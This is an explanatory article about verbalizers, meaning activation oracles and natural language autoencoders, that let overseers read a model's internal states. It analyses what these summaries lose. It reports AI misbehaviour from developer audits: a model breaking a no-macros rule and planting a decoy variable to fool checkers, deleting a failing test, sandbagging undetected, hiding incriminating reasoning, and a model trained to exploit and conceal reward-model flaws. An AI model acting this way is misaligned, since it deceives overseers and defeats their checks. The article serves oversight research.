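# What oversight loses when a model's internal states are summarized in natural language

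## Internal states, written reports and the overseer's problem

A large language model takes in text and produces text, but in between it computes with long lists of numbers, called its internal states. People cannot read these lists directly, so researchers have built tools to interpret them. One of the newest kinds, the verbalizer, is a language model trained to take one of these lists from another model, the target model, and write a few English sentences about it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the company, which makes the Claude models, has used verbalizers in safety audits of two models before their release.

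An overseer, meaning a person or program that checks a model for dangerous behavior, would like a report of what is going on inside the model, but a verbalizer's sentences are only a summary. They leave out much of what several thousand numbers contain, and they sometimes include claims that the numbers do not support. How much the omissions matter depends on whether the overseer needed the missing information.

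### Activations

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It replaces each token with a vector, an ordered list of numbers of fixed length, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer works on every vector in two steps. An attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a small neural network (an MLP) processes the result. Neither step overwrites the vector. As *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) sets out for Qwen2.5, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, each step computes an update and adds it to what was already there:

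*h*ₗ₊₁ = *h*ₗ + *a*ₗ + *m*ₗ

Here *h*ₗ is the vector that enters layer *l*, *a*ₗ is the update from attention, and *m*ₗ is the update from the MLP. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token. An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position.

The vectors from a conversation therefore form a grid, with a row for every layer and a column for every token. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives Qwen2.5-7B, a small model by current standards, 28 layers. *Reviser* (2026), a paper on text editing that uses the model as a reference size, lists 3,584 numbers per vector. A conversation of 1,000 tokens then produces 28,000 vectors, or about 100 million numbers. At the longest input the model accepts, around 128,000 tokens, it produces close to 13 billion numbers.

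A model needs thousands of numbers for one token because the vector at that position has to carry everything that later layers will use from it: the word itself, its role in the sentence, the topic, the apparent speaker and some indication of what comes next. The individual numbers don't have meanings of their own. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model represents more features than its vectors have dimensions, so the features overlap and each number takes part in many of them. On this view, directions carry the meaning. A direction is a pattern across the whole vector, and an activation can contain more or less of it.

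A verbalizer may read only a small part of the grid of layers and token positions. For example, *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*, which kitft released for Qwen2.5-7B on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reads only the output of layer 20, at a token the user chooses. The layer and token position together are the reading point, and the verbalizer describes the vector found there.

### Output, chain of thought and description

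The most familiar text an overseer can read is the model's output, including its answer, its code, and the commands it sends to other software. Many current models also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning in words before the answer. The verbalizer, rather than the target model, writes the descriptions generated from activations.

Chain of thought contains a good deal of information that the output omits. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gave 12 open-weight models multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer. In 10,506 cases, a model chose the wrong answer that the hint pointed to. Young searched the chain of thought and the answer in each case for words acknowledging the hint. These words appeared in both in 32.4% of cases, only in the chain of thought in 55.4%, only in the answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%.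 The last figure is rough, because a keyword search misses paraphrases and some of these cases may be ordinary mistakes that happened to match the hint. Still, an overseer who read only the answers would have missed most of the influence, and would probably have missed some even after reading the chain of thought as well.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) lists five conditions that must hold for reading the chain of thought to work. The model has to need written reasoning for complex problems. The writing has to be legible and match the computation the model performs. A monitor has to catch harmful behavior that shows up in the text, and reading the text has to add something to watching the model's actions. Developers now report that some of these conditions are weakening. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra, released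 in September 2026, as less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. In adversarial tests where OpenAI pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could underperform on purpose without detection. OpenAI also found the model better behaved overall than its predecessor, but concluded that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought.

Some computation leaves no trace in words. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) showed that frontier models can use filler tokens, a fixed, meaningless sequence that gives the model room to compute before it answers. The filler is the same for every question, so reading it reveals nothing about the reasoning. But the computation still passes through the activations, as all of a model's computation must, which is the basic reason for wanting a description of them.

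A case from the training of Claude Mythos Preview shows what an overseer hopes to gain from a verbalizer. Anthropic reported it in the model's system card (April 2026), which covers testing and safety. The instructions for a task ruled out macros, Python and scripts. The model used macros anyway, and at the top of its script it defined a variable that did nothing, No_macro_used=True. At those tokens, a verbalizer produced phrases such as "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics" and "possibly to cheat detection", although nothing the model wrote mentioned grading.

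An overseer who reads only the transcript sees a broken rule and a strange variable. The description adds a plausible motive, but anyone who read the script could guess the same motive from the variable's name. A verbalizer is a capable language model, so it might infer that motive from an activation containing much less. Anthropic also did not test whether the apparent reasoning about a grader affected what the model did.

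### Probes and sparse autoencoders

Older tools for reading activations return numbers. A linear probe tests for one property. A researcher collects activations from texts with and without the property, then fits a direction *w* and a constant *b* so that an activation *h* gets a high score *w*·*h* + *b* when the property is present. Every new property needs another probe and more labeled examples. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on without labeled examples. It approximates each activation as a sum *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … in which only a few of the strengths *f* differ from zero. A person or, often, another language model then has to label each direction by examining the texts that activate it most. Šekrst and Geld note that a label can predict when a direction will be active and still capture only something correlated with what the direction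 does.

Both tools give scores on fixed directions, whereas a verbalizer gives open-ended prose. Prose can mention things that nobody thought to look for. It can also express relations that are hard to convey in a list of scores, such as the model suspecting that the user is lying about her job. This freedom also creates a problem, which Anthropic explains in a post on activation oracles (verbalizers trained to answer questions about an activation). Suppose a model represents several facts about a user but has not concluded from them that the user is Irish. An oracle trained to predict demographics might draw that conclusion itself, and the overseer would then read a belief that the target model never formed. A linear probe has much less capacity for such inferences.

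The two kinds of tool can disagree, and it is not always obvious which to trust. The Mythos Preview system card contains a second case, in which the model deleted a test file after its own changes had made the test fail. The verbalizer's descriptions mentioned worry about grading over roughly a tenth of the tokens. A sparse autoencoder showed a feature related to knowingly breaking rules, but none for awareness of a grader. Anthropic was inclined to believe the verbalizer because the signal was so persistent and the autoencoder might be too small to have learned the relevant feature. That may well be right, but the task instructions mentioned a reward for passing tests, so the verbalizer could have produced much the same signal by repeatedly inferring worry about grading from the instructions.

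### Safety-relevant content

An overseer does not need most of what an activation contains, such as the grammar of a sentence or the formatting of a table. The content that matters for safety is the model's goals, beliefs about the situation, uncertainty, and plans. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) provides an example of each.

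A model's goals are what its behavior aims at, including aims it conceals. One test subject, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, was deliberately trained to exploit flaws in the reward model (the program that scores a model's answers during training) and to hide that it was doing so. Beliefs about the situation include who the user is, whether a tool can be trusted and, most importantly, whether the conversation is a test, because a model that recognizes a test may behave differently when it isn't being tested.

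A summary can lose the model's uncertainty, or how far it has settled on an answer. In one experiment, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, while the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, said that even numbers would earn a reward. Descriptions of the model's internal states described it as weighing odd and even answers without having committed to either. If they were accurate, a summary naming only the likelier answer would have wrongly implied that the model had decided, when an overseer most needed to know that it hadn't.

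Plans are commitments about later output. After Opus 4.6 read the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", descriptions of its activations already mentioned "rabbit", the rhyme it went on to use. A conditional plan takes effect only if something else happens first. The standard example is a backdoor, a behavior that training has tied to a trigger, so that the model acts normally until the trigger appears. Conditional plans seem the hardest to read from activations, because until the condition arises, the plan may exist only in the weights, the fixed numbers set by training, and not in the activations.

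Little of this content is easy to check. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, distinguishes truths about the input, truths determined by the hidden state itself, and truths about the model's whole process, such as what it intends. An overseer can use the transcript to verify claims about the input, but claims about goals, beliefs and plans mostly concern the hidden state or the process. Denamganaï argues that a tool that reads activations can outperform a reader of the transcript only on questions the transcript leaves open, so its descriptions are useful only where the overseer can't check them against the transcript.

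### Where the loss occurs

If a description of a model's internal states doesn't mention a hidden goal, the model may not have one, or the description may have left it out. The omission could have several causes, and the overseer would need to respond differently to each.

The information an overseer wants may be absent from the point where the verbalizer reads. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found this in the reward-exploiting version of Haiku 3.5. A verbalizer that read a layer just before the model's midpoint produced descriptions mentioning reward-model bias, the idea behind all of the model's odd habits. Verbalizers that read a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned particular habits but not the idea that connected them. Earlier work with a different method had also found no features for that idea at later layers. In such a case, a better verbalizer at the later layer would not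 help much, and the overseer has to look elsewhere in the grid.

Alternatively, the activation may hold content that the verbalizer leaves out. Descriptions are short, and an activation oracle answers the question it was asked, which may not have been the important one. Some content may also be hard to put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that a model with a backdoor may be unable to verbalize its trigger even where mechanistic tools can detect it. A probe can expose such an omission by detecting the missing content in the same vector. The remedy is then a longer description, a better question or a different verbalizer. If the probe finds nothing, the content could still be there in a form that a linear score does not pick up.

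Finally, the content may reach the text in a false or unusable form. One description of the rabbit couplet quoted a phrase about wearing a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the prompt. Anyone with the prompt can catch that error, but nobody has a comparable record of a model's intentions. A description can also be informative in general but fail on the point at issue. Denamganaï tested one released verbalizer, using its partner model, which turns descriptions back into activations, as the judge. The judge ranked the right description above descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was a fluent description with one claim falsified, the judge ranked the true description higher only 60.2% of the time, against 50% for guessing. With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points, that is weak evidence of any ability to tell the two apart. The claims in that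 test were about the conversation, where the truth is known. An overseer deciding between "the model intends to report the error" and "the model intends to hide the error" faces the same kind of choice without a transcript to check.

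## How activations are turned into text

A verbalizer learns to write whatever its training rewards, so an overseer who wants to know why a description is incomplete or wrong should look first at the training. Researchers train verbalizers in two main ways. An activation oracle learns from questions with known answers. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) learns to write descriptions that a second model can use to rebuild the activation. Both developed from a simpler method that needs no training.

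### From Patchscopes to LatentQA

In Patchscopes and SelfIE, two methods from 2024, the researcher copies an activation from the target model and inserts it into the prompt of another model, the reader, which then generates text. The researcher can insert the activation at the start, in place of a token, or at a later layer. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) uses both methods as zero-training baselines, since the reader is an ordinary language model that hasn't been trained for the task.

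The resulting text can be poor because an activation from deep inside a network is unlike a model's normal input. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave such activations to an untrained copy of the target model, it wrote nonsense.

LatentQA, which Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced later in 2024, trains the reader model to answer questions about activations. The researcher gives the target model a system prompt, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate, and collects activations from the conversation. Another model sees the system prompt and answers questions about the target's behavior, such as its tone. The reader gets the question and the activations but none of the conversation's text, and is trained to give the same answer.

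### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended this approach from narrow topics to questions of any kind. They trained oracles for four target models, among them Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 3.5. To ask whether a movie review is positive, a researcher might take three activations from layer 18 and write a prompt that contains the layer number, three placeholder tokens and the question. After the oracle's second layer, the software adds each activation *v* to the vector *h* at its placeholder:

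*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ · *v* / ‖*v*‖

The bars stand for a vector's length. The formula rescales *v* to the length of *h*, so activations from any layer are added at the same strength. This discards the activation's original length, so the oracle receives only its direction. The original LatentQA method replaced *h* instead of adding to it. When Karvonen and colleagues tried replacing *h* after the second layer, the vectors' length grew 100,000-fold during training.

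The oracle's training set has about a million examples. About 64,000 come from the LatentQA data, and 336,000 are yes-or-no questions adapted from seven existing datasets, about things such as whether a statement is true or which tense a sentence uses. The remaining 600,000 need no labels because the oracle receives activations from a passage and has to predict the text just before or after them.

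Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on facts that were not in the target model's prompt, so that an oracle could not succeed by reconstructing the prompt. In the game Taboo, a model gives hints about a secret word without saying it. Other researchers had fine-tuned (trained further) 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B, a Google model, to play this game, each with a different secret word. Karvonen and colleagues prompted each version to reveal its word, then asked the oracle to identify the word from the resulting activations. The oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method, although it had been trained only on activations from the original Gemma and not from the fine-tuned versions.

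The choice of tokens made a large difference. An oracle trained only on the LatentQA data scored 4.4% on Taboo when it received activations from the whole prompt and 21.6% when it received activations from only the token that opens the assistant's turn. Oracles also did not always beat simpler methods. In another test, a model followed hidden instructions encoded in its prompt. The oracle recovered 59% of them and the best earlier interpretability method recovered 52%, but Anthropic notes that plain prompting got the model to reveal more of them than either method.

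For the other test, PersonaQA, Karvonen and colleagues invented 100 people and gave each one attributes such as a country, a favorite food and a favorite sport. They shuffled the attributes so that a person's name gave no clue to them, then fine-tuned models on 500 short texts about each person. The prompt contained only "My name is" and the name, and the oracle had to supply an attribute such as the favorite food. Oracles for the open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for untrained readers. The oracle for Haiku 3.5 reached 35%, with little difference between training mixtures.

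These scores are low, but nobody knows how high a perfect reader of the activations would score. The fine-tuned models answered more than 80% of open questions about the people correctly, but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions about the same facts, which is close to guessing. The activations at a name may hold the facts only weakly, so even a good oracle could miss them. PersonaQA therefore shows that oracles can extract some information that the text does not contain, but not how much they miss.

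*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) attributes some of the oracles' weakness to the LatentQA data. Many of its questions are about details of a complicated prompt that may be hard to recover from the activations, so an oracle trained to answer them may learn to guess. To make replacement data, Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a target model's chain of thought in two and wrote a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from that part's activations. This change alone raised the chance-adjusted score on the paper's benchmark from 0.244 to 0.310. Training on the target model's own writing, reading five neighboring layers and doubling the injection strength brought it to 0.435. An oracle in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) receives activations from every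 layer of its target model, Qwen3.6-27B, with each layer's activations inserted at the corresponding layer of the oracle.

Even with better data, somebody has to know the answers an oracle is trained to give. Researchers can write answers about a system prompt or a movie review because they can read the text, but they have no known answers for what a model represents and never writes. An oracle has to generalize from questions about the text to questions about these unwritten representations.

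### The parts of a natural language autoencoder

NLAs don't need an answer key. An autoencoder compresses its input into a code and then rebuilds the input from that code. In an NLA, as Šekrst and Geld explain, an English description replaces the code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build an NLA from three copies of the target model. One copy stays frozen and supplies activations, one becomes the verbalizer (AV), and a shortened one becomes the reconstructor (AR).

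The verbalizer's prompt contains an instruction to describe a vector in four or five snippets of text, and a special token that marks where the vector goes. The software replaces that token's embedding, the vector that would normally represent it, with the activation *h* multiplied by a fixed factor. For open models, a workable rule is to scale the inserted vector to about the 75th percentile of activation lengths at the layer in question, which is much longer than a typical token embedding. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that a vector this long passes through the verbalizer's early layers nearly unchanged and reaches layers that can already process it. The verbalizer then samples a description *z* of fewer than 500 tokens, without access to the text that produced the activation.

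The reconstructor sees only the description. It has the target model's first *l* layers, where *l* is the layer that supplied the activation, and it reads *z* inside a short prompt that presents it as a summary of a text. At the last token it produces a layer-*l* vector *u*. This is not yet the vector they want because, as Šekrst and Geld point out, it is the state of a model that has just read a description inside a fixed prompt. A learned affine map, which multiplies *u* by a matrix and adds a constant vector, turns it into an estimate of the original activation:

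AR(*z*) = *Wu* + *b*

Training tries to minimize the average squared distance between each activation and its reconstruction:

*L* = E ‖*h* − AR(AV(*h*))‖²

E is the average over activations from a large body of text and over the descriptions the verbalizer might sample for each one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first scale every activation to length 1, so an NLA, like an oracle, carries no information about the original length.

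They report the quality of reconstruction as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − *L* / E ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²

Here *h̄* is the average activation, and the denominator is the squared error from guessing that average every time. An FVE of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than this guess, and an FVE of 1 means it is perfect. At 0.75, the squared error is a quarter of the guess's, so the typical error is still half as long as the typical distance between an activation and the average.

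### Training an NLA

In early experiments that trained the two models together from scratch, some runs produced garbled text even while FVE rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start, in which both models learn from summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. They cut texts off at random points and ask Claude for the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the activation at the cutoff, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. The warm start typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

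Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ask Claude what the model must be thinking about, a request that deliberately "leads the witness", as they put it. Claude sees the text but not the activation, so the verbalizer is first trained on informed guesses about what a model would represent. The researchers acknowledge that these guesses introduce unknown biases.

After the warm start, the two models train together on new activations, without summaries. At each step the verbalizer writes descriptions of a batch of activations, and both models update. The reconstructor's update is ordinary regression. It takes the descriptions as inputs and the true activations as targets, and its parameters θ move a small step against the gradient of the squared error:

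∇_θ ‖*h* − AR_θ(*z*)‖²

The verbalizer needs another method, because its output consists of sampled words and the gradient does not pass back through the sampling. It learns by reinforcement learning, with the negative error as its reward:

*r*(*h*, *z*) = −‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖²

For the open models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train the verbalizer with GRPO, an algorithm that compares the rewards for several descriptions of the same activation. It makes descriptions more likely if they score above the group's average and less likely if they score below it. Each update to the verbalizer treats the reconstructor, which is used to score the descriptions, as fixed, although the reconstructor also changes from one step to the next.

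A penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another, discourages the verbalizer from drifting too far from its earlier way of writing. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained NLAs for Qwen3-8B with the same basic recipe. They measured the divergence from the checkpoint where each run started and gave the penalty a weight of 0.01. The penalty protects the style of the Claude-written summaries, whose short paragraphs persist throughout training, but it does not prevent the writing from deteriorating. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that quality declined steadily, which may be partly because they applied a logarithm to the error before using it as a reward. They originally did this to limit the influence of a few extreme activations. In informal tests without the logarithm, training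 was slower but the writing was substantially better at the same FVE.

The finished NLAs reach an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. FVE grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each further gain of the same size takes more steps than the last. For Gemma-3-27B, reinforcement learning raised FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on 16 H100 processors, or about 600 processor-hours. Karvonen and colleagues needed 12 processor-hours to train their oracle on the smaller Gemma-2-9B. The verbalizer that kitft released for Qwen2.5-7B has an FVE of 0.752 on the kind of text it trained on.

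A reconstructor can reach much of a score in this range from a few words of the transcript, which an overseer already has. Bazzani and Mossing trained one on only the last 12 tokens of the original text, with no description, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. FVE is also an unreliable way to compare NLAs for different models. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE than those for two smaller Claude models but did best on four of five tests of what the descriptions revealed.

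### One activation through the loop

In one of Bazzani and Mossing's examples, Qwen3-8B processes a notice about a university event. The notice mentions Cornell gift cards as a prize and breaks off after saying that the Korean Language Program "would like to raise awareness of". The software copies the vector at the final "of" from layer 24, two-thirds of the way through the model.

The verbalizer receives this vector in the middle of its instructions. A trained verbalizer wrote three paragraphs describing a presentation by a student organization at UC Berkeley, promotion of a Korean language club at Loyola in Chicago, and a sentence about raising awareness that would probably continue with Korean culture or language learning. The topic, the purpose of the sentence and the likely continuation are right, but both universities are wrong.

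During training, the reconstructor would take these paragraphs as input and estimate the original vector. Suppose, for illustration, that the squared distance between the estimate and the vector is 0.20, and that the average for the eight descriptions in the group is 0.24. This description did better than average, so the update makes it more likely. Because GRPO gives the whole description a single reward, the update makes "Berkeley" more likely along with "Korean". Training also adjusts the reconstructor so that its estimate from the same paragraphs would be slightly closer to the vector next time.

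The loss measures only the distance between the original vector and the reconstructed one, so training favors accurate descriptions only when accuracy improves the reconstruction. A description that correctly named Cornell would earn a higher reward only if the name brought the reconstruction closer to the original. "Berkeley" may work nearly as well if the reconstructor treats it as a sign of an American university.

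A verbalizer and reconstructor could in principle develop a code that people can't read, or the verbalizer could copy out the source text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rely on the warm start and the penalty to keep the text readable. They rely on the length limit to prevent complete copying, since their training passages are longer than 500 tokens. Partial copying still occurs. Bazzani and Mossing's standard verbalizers repeated an average of 2.8 consecutive tokens from the source, and a version that received activations from 12 neighboring positions repeated 11.2.

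Chalnev independently developed almost the same design, called Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, it also pairs a verbalizer with a reconstructor and begins with supervised training, followed by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Denamganaï highlights a test in which Chalnev's descriptions could be matched to the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this mainly as a sign that the loop was working, not that the descriptions were good. That seems right, because a few distinctive details are enough to single out one activation among a thousand. Linear probes classified the same activations more accurately than the descriptions did.

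### Asking a question or reading what comes

The question an auditor asks an oracle can suggest an answer. If the question is whether the model represents the user as Russian, the oracle can give a plausible answer using little information from the activation. An NLA's verbalizer gets the same instructions every time, so when it mentions Russian, the idea has to come from the activation or from the verbalizer's own associations.

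Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used descriptions of activations to investigate why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English messages in another language. In one conversation that ended in a Russian reply, the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, and even before the user mentioned vodka. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". Across five such conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language the model would later use and hardly mentioned other foreign languages. The researchers suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response had not. Before reading the descriptions, they would have had little reason to ask an oracle about the user's first language.

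An overseer can't choose what an unprompted description covers. The description has room for only a few points, and training favors those that help reconstruction. Bazzani and Mossing tested this on math problems that Qwen3-8B had to answer without written reasoning. In the first 100 steps of training, descriptions became more likely to mention a plausible solution method. After that they became less likely to, although reconstruction kept improving. Likewise, an overseer who needs to know whether a model intends to report an error could read many descriptions that never mention this. With an oracle, the overseer could ask directly and at least get an answer.

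An NLA also takes a lot of compute, because it generates about 500 tokens for each activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. In longer transcripts, the overseer therefore has to choose which activations to have described, even when there is no need to choose a question.

Researchers can also turn an NLA's verbalizer into an oracle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the Opus 4.6 verbalizer at four stages of its training and fine-tuned each version on the LatentQA data. All four outperformed an oracle trained directly from Opus 4.6, which suggests that training a model to describe activations helps it answer questions about them. But more reinforcement learning did not reliably help, and the version from the warm start sometimes outperformed later ones. A preparation that takes less compute, training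 the model to reproduce the tokens that came before an activation, often worked about as well. After two or three million examples of this training, though, the resulting oracles generated attempts at the preceding text on one test instead of answering the question.

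## How much of a state a description can carry

An oracle's answer and an NLA's description are both far smaller than the vector they come from. Using information theory, the mathematics of compression and communication, we can calculate how much information a text of a given length can carry and what is lost when space is short. The calculations suggest that a short sentence is usually enough to report a single safety-relevant fact, but training on reconstruction error may barely reward a verbalizer for writing that sentence.

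### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A choice among eight equally likely options has 3 bits, because three yes-or-no questions settle it. For a fact *Y* that takes the value *y* with probability *p*(*y*), the formula is

entropy(*Y*) = −Σ *p*(*y*) log₂ *p*(*y*)

A fact has less entropy when one outcome is much more likely than the others. If a coin lands heads nine times in ten, each flip has only 0.47 bits of entropy, since an observer who always guesses heads is rarely wrong.

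Mutual information measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another, on average. *Translation from the Information Bottleneck Perspective* (2026), which applies the idea to human languages, gives the standard formula:

*I*(*X*;*Y*) = Σ *p*(*x*,*y*) log₂ [*p*(*x*,*y*) / (*p*(*x*) *p*(*y*))]

The sum runs over every pair of values. If *X* and *Y* are independent, *p*(*x*,*y*) equals *p*(*x*)*p*(*y*), so every logarithm is zero and the mutual information is zero. If *X* determines *Y*, the mutual information equals the entropy of *Y*.

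### Rate and distortion

A description that leaves things out is a form of lossy compression, like a photograph saved at low quality. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) explains the two quantities in the theory of lossy compression. Distortion is the amount of error one is prepared to accept, and rate is the amount of information about the input that the encoder must preserve to keep the error within that limit.

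For an NLA, let *H* be the activation and *Z* the description. Both are capital letters because they stand for random quantities: the verbalizer has to handle whatever activation comes along. The rate is *I*(*H*;*Z*), and the distortion is the expected squared error after reconstruction. The rate-distortion function gives the lowest rate that can achieve a given distortion *D*:

*R*(*D*) = min *I*(*H*;*Z*), subject to E ‖*H* − *Ĥ*(*Z*)‖² ≤ *D*

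The minimum is taken over every possible way of writing descriptions, and *Ĥ*(*Z*) is the best reconstruction from each description. No verbalizer and reconstructor can reduce the error to *D* with fewer bits, however long they are trained. A real NLA needs more bits, partly because its descriptions must be in English.

The rate is also smaller than the entropy of the text. A verbalizer samples its words, so it might describe the same activation as "large university" one time and "big university" another. That variation adds entropy to the text but no information about the activation.

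An activation is itself the result of lossy compression. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) applies the same formula to a network layer, but measures distortion as lost performance on the network's task. A layer can therefore drop whatever the model doesn't need, whereas an NLA can drop anything that hardly changes the vector, even if the model needs it.

### What a description loses about one fact

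*R*(*D*) concerns the activation as a whole, whereas an overseer usually cares about one fact *Y*, such as whether the model intends to report an error. The loss for that fact has an exact expression. Start with everything that the activation and the description together reveal about *Y*, and count it in two orders:

*I*(*Y*;*H*,*Z*) = *I*(*Y*;*H*) + *I*(*Y*;*Z*|*H*)

*I*(*Y*;*H*,*Z*) = *I*(*Y*;*Z*) + *I*(*Y*;*H*|*Z*)

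The vertical bar means "for someone who already knows". The verbalizer makes *Z* from *H* alone, so someone who already knows *H* learns nothing more about *Y* from *Z*, and *I*(*Y*;*Z*|*H*) is zero. Setting the two lines equal then gives

*I*(*Y*;*H*) − *I*(*Y*;*Z*) = *I*(*Y*;*H*|*Z*)

The right-hand side is the residual information, which is what the activation would still reveal about *Y* to someone who had read the description. Mutual information is never negative, so *I*(*Y*;*Z*) can't exceed *I*(*Y*;*H*). This result is the data processing inequality, by which processing a signal cannot add information about its source.

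For example, suppose the activation determines whether the model intends to report the error, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. The activation then carries 1 bit about *Y*. If a reader of the description could pick the right answer 60% of the time, the description would carry about 0.03 bits, and the other 0.97 bits would be residual information. That 60% is roughly the rate at which Denamganaï's judge told true descriptions from slightly falsified ones.

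The inequality also covers the verbalizer's own inferences, such as a guess that the user is Irish. That guess can be informative only because the activation contained the clues. Whether the target model also inferred that the user is Irish is a separate question, with a different *Y*.

Mutual information counts everything a reader with unlimited computing power could extract, which can be more than a real reader can use. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B passages and asked about their authors or origins, including when a book was written and what an essayist's native language was. They also asked the same questions with descriptions of Qwen3-8B's own activations in place of the passages. A description can't contain more information about a passage's origin than the passage itself. Yet under almost all of the 32 wordings of the question, Qwen3-8B answered more accurately from the descriptions,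 because they stated plainly what was hard for the model to use in the passages.

A model's fixed weights compute each activation from the text so far, so anyone with the weights, the transcript and unlimited time could work out everything in the activation. In that strict sense, the activation adds no information to the transcript. It helps real overseers only because they have limited time and ability and need information they can use. Estimating the residual information in practice therefore requires actual readers, such as trained probes, as well as the formula.

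### Which parts of an activation get bits

Rate-distortion theory also predicts what an efficient description leaves out. The clearest case is a vector with independent components that follow Gaussian (bell-curve) distributions. Using one more bit to describe such a component can cut its squared error to a quarter, so it is best to use each new bit on the component with the largest remaining error.

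Take an activation with only four components, and give them labels for illustration. Topic has variance 64, the likely next words 16, tone 4, and suspicion of being tested 0.25. The first bit goes to topic and reduces its error from 64 to 16. Topic and next words now need two bits each to come down to 1, and tone needs one. After six bits, each of these three has an error of 1:

| Component | Variance | Bits | Remaining error |
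|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 64 | 3 | 1 |
| Likely next words | 16 | 2 | 1 |
| Tone | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Suspicion of a test | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Total | 84.25 | 6 | 3.25 |

The shared error of 1 is the water level, usually written λ. A component with variance σ² above this level gets ½ log₂(σ²/λ) bits. A component below it gets none, and the reconstructor fills in its average value. FVE is high here, at 1 − 3.25/84.25 = 0.96, even though the description contains nothing about the model's suspicion that it is being tested.

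A larger bit budget would not help much at first. The suspicion gets no bits until the water level falls below 0.25, and by then the other three components have used nine bits and FVE has reached 0.99. An overseer who wanted the suspicion included within the six-bit budget could move one bit to it from topic. The error on the suspicion would fall by about 0.19, but the error on topic would rise by 3, and FVE, the measure used to train the NLA, would drop from 0.96 to 0.93.

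A component's variance is a poor guide to its importance, because its effect on behavior depends on the later layers, which can amplify a small component or ignore a large one. Real activations are not Gaussian, and the exact bit counts hold only for a code that compresses many activations together. Still, any method that minimizes squared error with a tight limit on bits will tend to drop small components.

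### The budget in bits

Bazzani and Mossing capped descriptions at 150 tokens. The Qwen models have a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, so one token can carry at most log₂ 152,000, or about 17.2 bits. A whole description can therefore carry at most about 2,600 bits.

That would not be enough for an isotropic Gaussian vector, which has the same variance in every direction. Suppose the vector has 3,584 components, as an activation of Qwen2.5-7B does. An FVE of 0.70 leaves 30% of the variance in each component unexplained. Reaching it takes ½ log₂(1/0.30) = 0.87 bits per component, or about 3,100 bits in all. NLAs scale every vector to length 1, but this hardly changes the total in so many dimensions.

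A text that used all 17.2 bits per token would look like tokens drawn at random, and readable English is much more predictable than that. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon had people guess unfamiliar passages one character at a time. In one passage of 129 letters and spaces, the reader's first guess was right 89 times. From experiments like this, Shannon estimated the entropy of ordinary literary English at roughly one bit per letter once the reader knows the preceding 100 letters. *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models* (Teahan and Cleary, 1996) reports that the range was wide, with a lower bound of 0.6 bits per character and an upper bound of 1.3. It also reports that in 1978 Cover and King had people bet on the next letter instead of guessing it, and found an upper bound of 1.25.

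More recent estimates use language models instead of human guessers. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, found that the models' estimates lie within Shannon's bounds when the context is 100 characters long. For web text, the estimates keep decreasing as the context grows to about 10,000 characters, but that slow decline matters little for a description of 600 or 700 characters. Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, give a per-token figure, which is more convenient here. Across 925 short stories, the average surprisal under a Llama model was 2.56 nats per token, or about 3.7 bits.

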